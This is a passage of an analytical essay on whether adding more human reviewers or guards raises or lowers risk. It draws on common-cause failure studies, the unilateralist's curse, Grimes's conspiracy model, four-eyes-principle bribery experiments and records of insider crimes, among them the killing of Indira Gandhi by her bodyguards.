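The example favours extra reviewers because it assumes that they miss different things. Suppose instead that 20 of every 100 harmful outputs look harmless to everybody, and each reviewer misses one in eight of the rest. A single reviewer still misses 30 in 100, as before, and two miss 21.25. The second reviewer therefore prevents a loss of 8.75 but adds an expected loss of 9.9 from leaks, so the organisation should have just one.

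How often components fail from a shared cause therefore matters, and engineers have an estimate for hardware. Jones (2025), in the NASA conference paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, writes that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. If a component fails 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures also disable any identical components, two components fail together about 0.11% of the time and three about 0.10%. Adding the second component cuts the risk by a factor of about nine, and adding the third hardly changes it. This fits Jones's advice that more than two or three identical units usually add little. If reviewers were like hardware, with 3 of their 30 misses shared, two would still be the best number in the example.

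Reviewers could easily share more of their mistakes than hardware does. Training them all the same way is cheaper, just as a second spacecraft is cheaper if it copies the first. *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* (Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema, 2004) analyzes this trade-off for the twin Mars rovers that NASA launched in 2003. Identical parts save the most in design costs, but one design error can disable both spacecraft.

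Dependence can also affect only part of a group. Julitz, Tordeux and colleagues (2024) simulated systems that work as long as M of their N components do. In one version a common cause affected every component, and in another it affected random groups of them. Dependence between components made the systems less reliable, as they expected. The group version probably better resembles a review team split between two contractors, where one contractor's bad training manual affects half the team.

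Redundancy can still be worthwhile. In *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009) objected to several influential articles arguing that "redundancy backfires" through common causes. They calculated a boundary between the cases where an extra component is worth having and those where it isn't, which depends on how common the shared causes are, how many components there already are, and what each costs relative to its benefit. They thought engineers would do better to reduce the shared causes than to deride redundancy. For reviewers, that might mean giving the second one a different source of information, such as a phone call to the patient, before considering a third.

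Dependence has the opposite effect on leaks. If a forged email would fool either all ten reviewers or none of them, the chance of a leak by this route is 1%, the same as for one reviewer, rather than 9.6%. But the two-person safeguard no longer helps, because an email that fools one member of a pair also fools the other, so the chance of a bad approval is 1% instead of 0.01%.

### Hurried hiring, collusion and the weakest reviewer

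The calculations so far give every reviewer a 1% chance of leaking. Bunn notes that some sites lower their standards when they hire quickly, so later recruits may be riskier. In the example with redaction, the third reviewer was worth adding because the hire saved 6.3 and added only 2.0 in expected leaks. If a hurried hire has a 4% chance of leaking, the third reviewer adds 7.8, which is more than the 6.3 saved, and the organisation should stay at two. The same person might have been worth hiring six months later, after proper checks.

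Collusion undermines approval rules more than it affects secrecy, since one person can leak alone. The 0.43% risk under the any-two rule holds only if reviewers become corrupt independently. Suppose instead that a corrupt reviewer asks all nine colleagues for help and each has a 5% chance of agreeing. The chance of finding at least one accomplice is then 37%, and the overall risk rises from 0.43% to 3.8%. With random pairs, the corrupt reviewer can ask only the assigned partner, and the risk rises from 0.01% to 0.11%. Random assignment therefore still protects much better, provided that reviewers can't agree in advance to help each other whenever they are paired. The 5% is an assumption, and measuring how readily people collude takes experiments.

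An outside attacker may look for the reviewer most likely to take a bribe. Suppose nine of the ten would each accept with probability 0.1% and the tenth, who has large debts, with probability 9.1%. The average is still 1%, which is the success rate of an attacker who approaches one reviewer at random, but an attacker who knows about the debts succeeds 9.1% of the time. If the attacker has that knowledge and only one chance, an extra reviewer adds risk only if they are more likely to take a bribe than everyone already there. Careful hiring and help with debts can therefore matter more than the size of the team.

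The attacker might also approach the reviewers one after another. The risk then depends a good deal on whether those who refuse report him. If nobody does, he eventually finds any corruptible reviewer, and the risk with ten reviewers at 1% each is 9.6%, as in the simple formula. If half of those who refuse report him, and a report ends the attempt, the risk is about 2.0%. It stays at about 2.0% with a hundred reviewers, where the simple formula gives 63%, because somebody will almost certainly report him before he has asked many people. A large team is therefore more dangerous in the kind of plant that concerned Westrum, where nobody passes on bad news.

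### Honest people who can each act alone

Vetting and reporting offer little protection against a reviewer who leaks from a sense of duty. Several reviewers might read a conversation in which a user seems to be planning a crime, but telling the police would do more harm than good. Even if most of them see this, one who doesn't can still tell the police.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calculates how this risk grows with the size of the group. In its model, N people consider an initiative, such as publishing a secret. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each can go ahead alone. Nobody knows the initiative's true value. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low, and each person acts if their estimate is above zero. When the true value is negative,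 the initiative should not happen, but it will if the most optimistic person's estimate is positive.

If p is the chance that one person wrongly judges a harmful initiative to be good, the chance that at least one of N people does is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for leaks. Bostrom and colleagues gave an example in which nobody is corrupt or biased, errors in judgment are normally distributed, and the initiative's true value is one standard deviation below zero. A single person gets this wrong 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

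The problem also occurs in reverse when each person has a veto. If ten reviewers must all approve, and a good answer's true value is one standard deviation above zero, the same arithmetic gives an 82% chance that at least one of them blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues mention the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, any one of which can block a resolution.

They proposed a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone become less willing to do so. These people can share information and try to agree, though that doesn't work if the dispute is about whether to share the information. They can also set a higher bar for acting alone, because the others have probably considered the same question and decided against it. If true values vary as much as the errors do, two people who could each act alone should act only if their own estimate exceeds about half a standard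 deviation, and four should act only if it exceeds a full one.

Majority voting also works well. In the example, when five people act separately, at least one goes ahead with a harmful initiative 58% of the time, whereas a majority favours it only 3% of the time. An organisation can enforce a vote on approvals by requiring three votes out of five before the system releases an answer. It can't enforce a vote on whether to tell the police or the press, because anyone who can read a conversation can repeat it. That vote works only if anyone outvoted accepts the result.

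One objection is that a society where people conform may lose more than it gains. Bostrom and colleagues raised it themselves, using the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most others with the necessary clearance presumably opposed the leak, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that it is not at all clear that their principle would have improved history, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, relies on this concession. They replied to the objection that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that a wider electorate, including the public, might have voted for Ellsberg. They added that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case a tendency to act alone would have helped correct for that.

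The dispute matters for reviewers because, in the model, a disclosure is a mistake only if it does harm overall. A reviewer who reveals that a company is hiding dangerous failures threatens the company but may protect everyone else. Adding reviewers makes both harmful and beneficial disclosures more likely.

### How long a secret lasts

The best-known attempt to measure p used disclosures of the second kind. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that huge scientific conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come out. If N people know a secret and each has a chance p of exposing it in a year, the chance of exposure in one year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes called this φ, treated it as the average number of exposures per year, and assumed that they occur at random at a steady rate. The chance that the secret is out after t years is then:

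1 − e^(−tφ)

To estimate p, Grimes took three real scandals, assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and worked backwards.

| Scandal | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Chance of exposure per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's mass surveillance programme PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4 in a million |
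| Faulty forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest figure, which favors the conspirators. Even so, a moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years. The risk of exposure stays below 5% only if no more than about 2,500 people share a secret for five years, or 125 for a century.

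*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that Grimes's formula works only when the number of people stays constant. Grimes had also used it for groups that shrink as members die, and some of his curves showed a decline over time in the chance that the secret was already out. The commenter compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula for changing groups. His results for groups of constant size stand because they didn't depend on the faulty step.

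Oddly, the 95% point in the constant version never comes before 3.0 years, however many people are involved, because φ is a probability and can't exceed 1. Replacing φ with N × p, which has no such ceiling, lowers the moon-landing figure from 3.7 years to about 1.8. For a group of ten, the two calculations give practically the same answer.

The estimate of p is a much bigger problem. In the same discussion, Martin Robbins objected that nobody could derive a general value from three cases when one was over 50 times the others. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) added that the three cases are a biased sample because all three secrets came out. Including secrets that are still safe would lower p, but nobody can count them. Counting an agency's whole staff as insiders, however, makes the estimate too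 low. If only 300 of the 30,000 employees had known enough about PRISM to expose it, the same calculation would make p a hundred times larger.

Hagen also noted, following the philosopher M Dentith, that none of the whistleblowers had been a conspirator. Frederic Whitehurst had taken no part in the fraud he exposed at the FBI laboratory. Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service, and doctors had been describing it openly in medical journals. This weakens the argument about moon landings but matters less for reviewers, who also come across other people's secrets through their work.

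For a small team, the result depends heavily on p, which is uncertain. Ten people have a 0.4% chance of exposing a secret within a century at Grimes's lowest rate, and a 22% chance at the FBI rate. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, concluded that arguments of this type can't rule out small conspiracies that never need new members. All three whistleblowers acted to stop a wrong, so their cases are of little use for estimating how often reviewers sell customer data for money. That estimate has to come from records of people who did.

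### Hiring faster than the organisation can supervise

All these calculations assume that an organisation chooses the number of people once. In practice, managers hire, see what happens and hire again. Ghaffarzadegan simulated this process with system dynamics, a method for modelling how quantities affect one another over time. In the simulation, a site starts with eight guards and needs ten. Managers notice the shortfall after a delay and hire to close it. Without any of Sagan's three problems, security rises smoothly to the target and stays there.

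Ghaffarzadegan then added infiltrators to the model. The site can properly supervise ten guards. As the force grows beyond that, each guard becomes more likely to be an infiltrator, and each infiltrator makes the attackers much stronger. Security now rises at first, then falls before it reaches the target. The managers respond as before, by hiring more guards, which strains supervision further, and they stop only when they reach the limit of their budget.

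Shirking alone did not have this effect. Managers had to hire many more guards than they should have needed, but security still settled at the target. Combined with infiltration, shirking made the fall worse, because less effective guards led to more hiring. Overcompensation, which here meant opening more risky facilities, didn't cause a collapse by itself either, but it used up any spare protection until the site was vulnerable to infiltrators. In the version published in 2008, Ghaffarzadegan emphasised that a weaker enemy only delayed this. When the site expanded its supervision in step with hiring, security reached the target and stayed there even with all three problems present.

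Nearly all of the infiltration effect results from the numbers chosen for the model. When the force exceeds the site's supervisory capacity by 10%, each guard's chance of being an infiltrator is 0.001. When it exceeds it by 20%, the chance is 0.01. With the security target set at 1, the equations give long-run security of 0.99 with eleven guards and 0.55 with twelve, so adding one guard nearly halves it. If the chance of infiltration had kept rising only as fast as it did over the first 10%, security with twelve guards would have been 1.02, just above the target. If the chance had stayed constant at any level, security would never have fallen as the force grew. Ghaffarzadegan offered no data to support the tenfold increase, and noted that empirical research on security is difficult.

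In the engine model, by contrast, a constant chance of fire is enough to make extra engines harmful. The simulation is closer to Bunn's gunfight, because an infiltrator strengthens the enemy without disabling the other guards.

The result for shirking also depends on an assumption. Ghaffarzadegan never let a guard's effectiveness fall below 55%, so a large enough force can always make up for shirking. By the simulation's figures, ten guards reach the target, twelve provide only 84% of the necessary strength, and it takes about eighteen to match the strength of ten. Under the steeper of Bunn's multiplying curves, which has no such minimum, no number of extra guards would make up the difference.

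Supervision is more believable as a remedy than the numbers are, because it only has to make people less likely to turn or get them caught sooner. But the simulation assumes that supervision costs nothing, and it leaves out that each supervisor is another insider. If one supervisor oversees ten reviewers and one manager oversees ten supervisors, every hundred reviewers need eleven more people above them. That adds modestly to the headcount, but a supervisor who can open every case that ten reviewers handle can leak more than any one of those reviewers.

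## Laboratory experiments on adding a second decision-maker

Economists have studied how readily one insider will help another with a corrupt deal in experiments with volunteers and small sums of money. Most use a bribery game that Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999) devised, in which one player can pay another, who acts as an official, for a favour that harms people outside the deal. Later versions add a second official who must also agree, a two-person rule that businesses call the four-eyes principle. Adding this official made bribery rarer in some versions and nearly twice as common in one.

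### The bribery game

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, used a three-step version of the bribery game. The briber and the official each start with 12 units of play money, worth five cents apiece. First, the briber sends the official anything from 0 to 12 units, and the experimenter triples the payment because money is assumed to matter more to a poor official than to a rich briber. Second, the official accepts or rejects the bribe. An official who rejects it keeps only the original amount, and the rest goes to the public. Third, an official who has accepted chooses whether to deliver the favour. Delivering it costs the official 4 units, earns the briber 16 and costs the public 24. If the official doesn't deliver it, the public loses only 4.

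With a bribe of 5, a completed deal leaves the briber and the official with 23 units each, a gain of 11 apiece, and the public loses 24. In some sessions the public was represented by four other people in the room, and in others by a donation to Doctors without Borders. The players behaved much the same either way.

Abbink and colleagues found that players return favours, and that this was enough to sustain bribery. The harm to others had no apparent effect. A purely selfish official would take the money and do nothing, and a briber who foresaw this would send nothing. Playing ten rounds wouldn't change that, because selfish players would have no reason to deliver in the last round, so they would have no reason to earn trust in the ninth, and so on back to the first.

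### Two officials in Munich

Schikora's 192 participants played ten rounds in fixed groups. Some bribers dealt with one official and others with two who had to agree. The two officials first chose separately. If they disagreed, each learned the other's choice and both chose again. If they still disagreed, they had one minute to exchange typed messages. After that, any remaining disagreement counted against the briber, so either official could block a deal by holding out.

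In one version, each of the two officials received the whole tripled bribe, so each could gain as much as a lone official. In another, they split both the bribe and the cost of the favour.

| Arrangement | Average bribe, out of 12 | Deals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One official, ten rounds with the same briber | 3.18 | 25% |
| One official, five rounds with each of two bribers | 3.16 | 25% |
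| Two officials, each receiving the full bribe | 3.58 | 47% |
| Two officials splitting the bribe | 4.15 | 42% |

If two officials each agreed a quarter of the time, independently, both would agree about 6% of the time. This estimate is rough because the 25% averages over large bribes, small bribes and rounds in which the briber sent nothing. Suppose half of the offers succeed half the time with one official and the other half never succeed. One official would then agree 25% of the time, and two deciding independently would both agree 12.5% of the time. Differences between officials also raise the joint rate, since two easily tempted people will sometimes be paired.

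But none of this can explain 47%, because the chance that both officials agree can't be higher than the chance that one does, however alike they are. Having a second official must have changed what the players did.

Bribers sent about 30% more to a pair of officials who split the bribe than to a single official, apparently to make up for the split. When each official in the pair got the full bribe, the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Low bribes were also less likely to succeed with these pairs than with single officials, and high bribes were more likely to, which gives bribers a reason to offer more. In Schikora's statistical model, a bribe of 3 succeeds 20% of the time with one official and 17% with two who each receive it in full, while a bribe of 8 succeeds 56% of the time with one and 72% with two.

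In the version where each official received the full bribe, the two initially disagreed about delivering the favour in 51 of 160 possible deals. The reluctant official could have stopped any of these, but 37 (73%) went through. When the officials shared the bribe, they initially disagreed on 93 deals, and 49 (53%) went through. The calculation for ten reviewers, by contrast, assumed that a colleague would agree to collude 5% of the time.

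Schikora also sorted the 132 statements in the officials' messages. More than half were about strategy, mostly that they should deliver the favour so that the briber would pay again. One official warned that "otherwise we won't get any profit in the next period(s)". About 12% mentioned the harm to others, and most of those also argued about profit. When an official raised the harm, an argument for returning the favour followed more than three quarters of the time, and 82% of those exchanges ended in a corrupt deal. Schikora argues that two people are better than one at working out that a corrupt relationship pays in the long run, and that the official with the best argument for profit wins the discussion.

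Persuasion explains the increase but not why the veto failed to reduce corruption. If the officials' first choices had been final, 24% of deals would have succeeded with full bribes and 22% with shared ones. Those rates are about the same as for a lone official, although requiring a second signature should have made them much lower. Earlier conversations may have influenced some of those first choices, since the same two people kept meeting.

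These percentages also need careful interpretation because a deal counts as failed both when the official refuses the bribe and when he pockets it and does nothing. Schikora found that pairs delivered more often than lone officials, but found no significant difference in how often they accepted bribes. So the second official made corruption more reliable, but the lone officials weren't clearly more honest. That added reliability is still bad for an organisation, because an attacker gains little from bribing a reviewer who takes the money and then blocks the answer anyway.

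### Thirty seconds to talk

Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, tested whether talking was the problem. In this student project at the University of Passau, 177 people played in groups of one firm and two officials. The firm could offer a fixed bribe, which took effect only if both officials accepted. Only some pairs of officials could type messages to each other for 30 seconds before deciding. Horten reshuffled the groups after each of the five rounds, so no pair could count on meeting again. Accepting the bribe completed the deal, so officials couldn't take the money and do nothing in return.

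| Response to a bribe | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| An individual official accepts | 50% | 52% |
| Both accept | 25% | 41% |
| Both reject | 25% | 38% |
| One accepts and one rejects | 50% | 21% |

Without messages, each official accepted the bribe half the time and both accepted a quarter of the time, as independent approvers would. With messages, both accepted 41% of the time, compared with the 27% that independence would predict. Individuals were no more willing to take a bribe after talking, but they were more likely to do the same thing as their partner, and joint refusals also became more common. In most of the messages, the officials just told each other whether they would accept or asked what the other would do.

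This effect is milder than in Munich, where the officials willing to be bribed usually got their way. Perhaps the Munich pairs had more to argue about because each could point to future bribes from the same briber.

In Horten's experiment, firms also offered bribes less often when the officials could talk, in 54% of games instead of 67%. Completed deals rose only from 17% to 22% of all games, including those without an offer, and that difference could easily be chance. The experiment is better evidence about how two people coordinate than about how corrupt they are, because the players received snacks instead of cash and the harm to society consisted of Horten tearing up a blank sheet of paper for each completed deal.

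Frank, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, found that groups in both Germany and China were more corrupt than individuals, whether they were paying bribes or taking them, except that German women behaved more honestly in groups than alone. Li, Bühren and Frank (2015) published the replication data as *Converted data*, which covers 504 students at the universities of Kassel and Nankai. Horten reports that the three members of each group could talk and had to agree on one decision, and that the most active members in the chat were also the most corrupt.

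Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, instead put two people on the briber's side. Both had to agree to pay, as when a company requires two signatures on a payment, and Horten notes that they couldn't talk. Adding the second person made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

So repetition doesn't produce collusion by itself. The Munich pairs, who became more corrupt, could talk and could meet again. Horten's pairs could talk but couldn't rely on meeting again, and they mostly coordinated. The experiments also differ in other ways, including which side had the second person, so properly separating the effects of talking and meeting again would take a single experiment that varied both.

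### A price the briber has to guess

Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that the four-eyes principle significantly reduced corruption because it made bribers less certain how much to offer. A briber may not know the lowest bribe an official will accept, and with two officials the briber has to guess two such amounts.

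Suppose (with invented numbers) that each official's minimum is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. An offer of 5 succeeds half the time with one official. Offering 5 to each of two costs twice as much and succeeds only a quarter of the time. To get back to roughly even odds, the briber must offer 7 to each, or 14 in total.

Fan and colleagues then added intermediaries who knew the lowest bribe an official would accept, and the benefit of the four-eyes principle disappeared. In the example, a briber who knows both prices never offers too little and pays 11 on average, which is still more than bribing one official would cost.

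ECONtribute's *Biases About Bribery in Certain Countries Facilitate Corruption* describes an international bribery game in which players misjudged how often people acting as officials would accept a bribe. They expected 42% of Americans and 47% of Russians to accept, but 56% of Americans and 33% of Russians did. A briber who relies on a country's reputation will waste offers on people who refuse and overlook people who would have accepted.

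An outsider who wants to bribe two reviewers has the same problem, and it is worse if he doesn't know which two will get his case. But a corrupt reviewer can act as the intermediary, because he knows which colleagues are short of money or resent the company and can sound them out informally. A briber can also learn the price without an intermediary by dealing with the same people repeatedly. In Schikora's experiment, bribers met the same officials for ten rounds and saw after each round whether their offer had worked.

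### Partners who can cheat each other

Splitting the bribe did surprisingly little to stop corruption in the Munich experiment. Bribery succeeded 42% of the time when the officials shared a bribe, even though the bribers had raised their offers, and 47% of the time when each official got the full amount. The difference was borderline statistically significant. However, the officials shared the money equally and automatically, while real accomplices have to trust each other to divide it.

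Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues (2024), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma*, studied that problem with a game. In Rome, 378 students played 30 rounds in fixed groups of six. In each round, they could take a safe 2 units or try to team up with someone. Within each team, the first player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw the report, then rolled another die and reported a number. If the reports matched, each player earned that number. If the second player reported exactly one less, the second player earned the sum of both numbers and the first got nothing. Otherwise, neither earned anything.

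Two honest players would earn only 1.07 units each on average, so teaming up made sense only for people who planned to lie. The best joint plan was for both to report sixes and earn 6 units each, but the second player could earn 11 by reporting a five instead.

Collusion worked best when everyone could see what all the members of their group had reported in the previous round. Players then chose to team up 94% of the time and betrayed each other least. When they saw only their current partner's last report, they chose to team up 82% of the time if they knew who the partner was and 84% if they didn't. By chance, the first condition had more experienced participants, but the difference remained after Andrighetto and colleagues adjusted for this. People who lied more on their own were also more likely to betray a partner.

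This suggests a risk in letting reviewers browse each other's approval records, because a corrupt reviewer might use them to work out whom to approach. There is weak evidence that openness to outsiders, by contrast, reduces bribery. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compared behaviour in bribery experiments with countries' rules on public integrity and found less bribery where government decision-making was more open. However, most of the rules it examined had no significant link with bribery, and countries differ in many ways besides their rules.

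### From students to staff

The bribery game is one of many experiments in which people can lie together for money. In *Collaborative Dishonesty*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) pooled data from 10,923 participants across 123 experimental conditions. They scored each group from 0% for an honest report to 100% for the most profitable lie, and the average across conditions was about 36%.

The most common task was a dice game like the one in Rome, but without the option of betrayal. Second players matched the first player's number 52% of the time, compared with the one time in six expected from honest pairs. Pairs reported double sixes ten times as often as honest pairs would have. Second players were also more likely to match in every round when the first player reported a six in every round (68%, compared with 26% otherwise). Mathilde Tønnesen and colleagues repeated the dice experiment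 with individuals, pairs who could talk and pairs who couldn't, and communication again encouraged cheating, according to Aarhus BSS's *Communication encourages groups to cheat*.

In the combined data, groups of three lied about as much as pairs. If approvers influence each other as these players did, a third approver adds less protection against a corrupt agreement than multiplying each approver's probability of agreeing to it would suggest.

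Dishonesty levels in laboratory experiments are a poor guide to the workplace. In the studies that Leib and colleagues could compare group by group, the average score was 47% in laboratories and 13% in the field. Most of the field studies ran the same tasks outside a laboratory. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, the gap was still 27 percentage points. Leib and colleagues suspect that people who sign up for paid experiments care more about money and less about looking honest. By the same reasoning, two vetted employees would probably sell an approval far less often than 47% of the time.

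There is some direct evidence that choosing the right people helps. Leib and colleagues describe an experiment by Gross and De Dreu, who first tested whether participants tended to follow rules. Pairs of rule-followers scored 16%, and pairs of rule-breakers scored 41%. Even though the rule-followers had nothing to fear from being caught, screening reduced collusion a good deal, but it did not eliminate it.

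Nobody in the Munich game could be caught. Delivering the favour carried a fixed cost instead of a risk of punishment, and an official who disapproved could block the deal but not report his colleague. This may matter a lot, because Abbink and colleagues found that a small risk of expulsion without pay significantly reduced bribery, although players tended to underestimate the risk. Horten puts that risk at 0.3% for each corrupt deal. A colleague who might report it to the boss is surely a bigger threat. Leib has suggested forgiving whistleblowers for their own part in the wrongdoing, which would also give accomplices a reason to distrust each other.

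Because the stakes were small, these experiments could overstate or understate dishonesty in real workplaces. The largest possible bribe in Munich was 60 cents, or €1.80 after tripling, and the harm was about a euro. An employee has a job to lose and might think a stranger's medical record worth protecting. But a criminal can offer a reviewer several months' pay. Leib and colleagues found that larger incentives were associated with more lying in tasks like the dice game, where people report in turn, but no group in their data could gain more than $50.

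Knowing that a lie harms others may not restrain people much once they decide together. Across all the tasks, groups lied less when their lies cost other participants or a charity money, but Leib and colleagues found no such effect in the tasks where a group made one joint decision. This fits the Munich messages, in which arguments based on concern for others usually failed to persuade. Two reviewers who discuss a case before approving it are making a joint decision, while two who record their verdicts separately are closer to Horten's silent pairs, who agreed no more often than expected by chance.

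The bribery game also leaves out the main reason for hiring a second reviewer, which is to catch what the first one missed, such as a wrong dose or a false statement. The officials have nothing to check, so the game measures the harm from an added insider but not the benefit. Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2025) studied a task closer to a reviewer's job. Their referees judged workers' performance and awarded a bonus to those who scored above a threshold, and both bribes and lobbying distorted the judgments. Adding a second referee to that experiment, with and without a chance to talk, would show how many honest mistakes the second one catches and how often the two collude to take a bribe.

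## Records of guards and other trusted staff who turned

Records of insiders' crimes fill some of the gaps left by laboratory games, because real insiders risk prison, sometimes for sums that no experimenter could offer. Bunn and Sagan's guide for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collects many such cases for managers of nuclear sites. In *Insider Threats* (2017), a recorded panel at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), Sagan recalled that his exchange with Bunn about guards had made them both notice how little good empirical work on insiders existed.

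According to the guide, every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known involved an insider. Guards committed 41% of the insider thefts in one database of guarded non-nuclear sites, and groups of insiders committed about 10% of the crimes in one database. These figures are all shares of crimes, but the risk of adding a guard depends on the base rate, which is how often something happens per person per year in a defined group.

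### Sixty-two insider crimes

Bunn and Sagan describe some of the thefts behind the nuclear claim but don't give a full list. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a trusted longtime employee, stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a plant in Podolsk, Russia. In 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms, potentially enough for a bomb. In the thefts whose circumstances are unknown, nobody had noticed that anything was missing, and Bunn and Sagan infer that insiders were responsible for those too.

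*Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials*, published by the Nautilus Institute, reports that nearly all the stolen weapons-usable material that authorities have seized seems to have come from plants that process it in bulk, where an insider can remove a little powder or liquid at a time. The inference that insiders were responsible is therefore plausible. But the insider share of thefts may partly reflect how well the outer defences work, because if a site's fences and guards stop every outsider, insiders will commit all of its thefts, however loyal the staff are on the whole.

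For both percentages, Bunn and Sagan cite *Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), a report that RAND, an American research organisation, prepared for the US Department of Energy. The researchers had few nuclear crimes to study, so they looked for ordinary crimes that resembled what a nuclear thief or saboteur might do. They started with 97 incidents from older RAND databases, press reports and interviews with detectives. Some of the incidents happened before 1980 and the rest in the following decade. The researchers dropped 22, mostly because too little was known or the case was unsolved, and another 13 because the employers, mostly armoured-car companies and banks, wouldn't talk.

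The remaining 62 crimes include bank burglaries, a rigged lottery and the theft of 343 dresses by a department store housekeeper, who took about four a week.

In Hoffman and colleagues' database, guards took part in 41% of crimes against guarded targets. They don't give the numbers behind this figure, but their separate counts for different types of crime add up to 15 involving guards, which would be 41% of about 37. An earlier RAND study found 36%, but this is weak confirmation because the later database reused cases from the earlier one.

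At least 13 of the 62 crimes involved armoured-car companies, where guards make up much of the staff and carry the money. We can't tell whether guards are riskier than their colleagues without knowing how many of each these employers had. If guards were 10% of the staff and committed 41% of the crimes, each guard was about six times as likely as a colleague to be a culprit. If they were 70% of the staff, each was less than a third as likely. Hoffman and colleagues warned that their sample was selective and could not support predictions about dangerous insiders.

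Bunn and Sagan's 10% figure doesn't match its source. In the RAND database, insiders conspired only with each other in 12 of the 62 crimes, or 19%. In another eight, several insiders worked with outsiders. More than one insider therefore took part in 20 crimes, or 32%, about three times the reported share.

Most of the 12 insider-only conspiracies had no two-person rule to defeat, so they are limited evidence against such rules. The thieves usually had access already, and Hoffman and colleagues thought the thieves joined forces mainly for psychological support. Only two of the conspiracies, both in post offices, needed a particular person's help. In one of them, a supervisor whose job was to check the clerks' cash tallies at the end of the day hid their thefts by signing the tallies as correct when money was missing. Eight employees took part, and $104,500 disappeared.

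Another case is strong evidence against the assumption that insiders turn independently. In the coin department of a Federal Reserve Bank branch, 11 of the 16 employees belonged to a ring that stole more than $60,000 over two years. If each employee had had a 10% chance of becoming a thief, independently of the others, a department of 16 would contain 11 or more thieves about once in 37 million. Some of them must have recruited others, or they all found the same weakness and saw each other using it. No supervisors watched the work, and the branch did no background checks.

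Outsiders took part in 32 of the crimes. The insider proposed the crime in 12 of these, an outsider proposed it in nine, and it is unclear who did in the other 11. In 19 of the 32, the accomplices already knew each other, often as friends, relatives or lovers. Strangers who seek out vulnerable staff, such as those with gambling debts, are a real danger, but people a reviewer already knows may be a more common one.

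It is also unclear whether new recruits are the riskiest. Just over half of the insiders with a known length of service had worked for their employer for three years or less. But a 1980 NRC study found that people who conspired rarely did so in their first two years, and that more than half had worked there for six to ten years. Both findings are hard to interpret without knowing how long the honest staff had worked there.

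In these records, weak supervision was the most common problem that made the crimes possible. In eight of the 62 cases, the employer had left one person solely responsible for something valuable. A Nevada bank had a policy against letting an employee open the vault alone but didn't enforce it. The vault manager came back at night with two accomplices and took $2.7 million.

After the crimes, some employers added people and others restricted access. One museum more than tripled its guard force. An electronics company stopped letting guards work alone. Another museum cut the number of people with master keys to three and banned anyone from being in the building alone. Hoffman and colleagues didn't measure whether thefts fell afterwards, so these changes show what managers thought would help.

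### Two guards at a gate

In June 1984 the Indian army entered the Golden Temple in Amritsar, a Sikh holy place, to drive out armed militants. The prime minister, Indira Gandhi, and her family then received death threats, and officials posted extra security staff at her residence. H. D. Pillai, who ran her personal security, later said that they had wanted to prevent an attack from outside and hadn't foreseen one from within the house. Other officials suggested keeping Sikh bodyguards on the outer perimeter. Gandhi refused, because she could hardly call herself secular if she removed people of one community from her own home.

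On 31 October 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's Sikh guards killed her. The Supreme Court of India's *Kehar Singh & Ors. vs. State (Delhi Admn.)* (1988) describes how they arranged to be on duty together. Both knew she would walk through the gate between her house and her office that morning. Beant Singh, a sub-inspector, swapped duties with a colleague so that he would be at the gate. Satwant Singh, a constable assigned to another post, said he had dysentery and was moved to the sentry booth by the gate because it was near a latrine. When she came down the path shortly after nine, Beant Singh fired five shots from his revolver and Satwant Singh fired 25 from a carbine.

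Sagan said in the CISAC panel that the guards shot Indira Gandhi when they were alone with her. But the court record names four other people who were with her, including two police officers, one of whom was shot in the thigh. Other officers seized both killers within moments. Bunn's argument for a large force relies on loyal guards outnumbering the traitors. They probably did here, but they could act only after the shooting had started.

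The swaps matter for anyone who plans to assign reviewers at random, because random pairs protect against collusion only if people can't trade places afterwards. A decent supervisor grants requests to trade a shift or to be near a toilet.

At first sight the case also fits Sagan's worry about added guards, because Bunn and Sagan describe Satwant Singh as newly added. Other accounts make this less certain. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Assassination Report Stirs Crisis in India*, a government commission found that one of Gandhi's aides had been instrumental in "re-posting" both men as her bodyguards months before the killing, which suggests that they had guarded her before. EBSCO's *Satwant Singh*, a short biography, puts him in her bodyguard from July 1983, long before the threats. (It also has him finishing his training five months after that, so its dates aren't reliable.)

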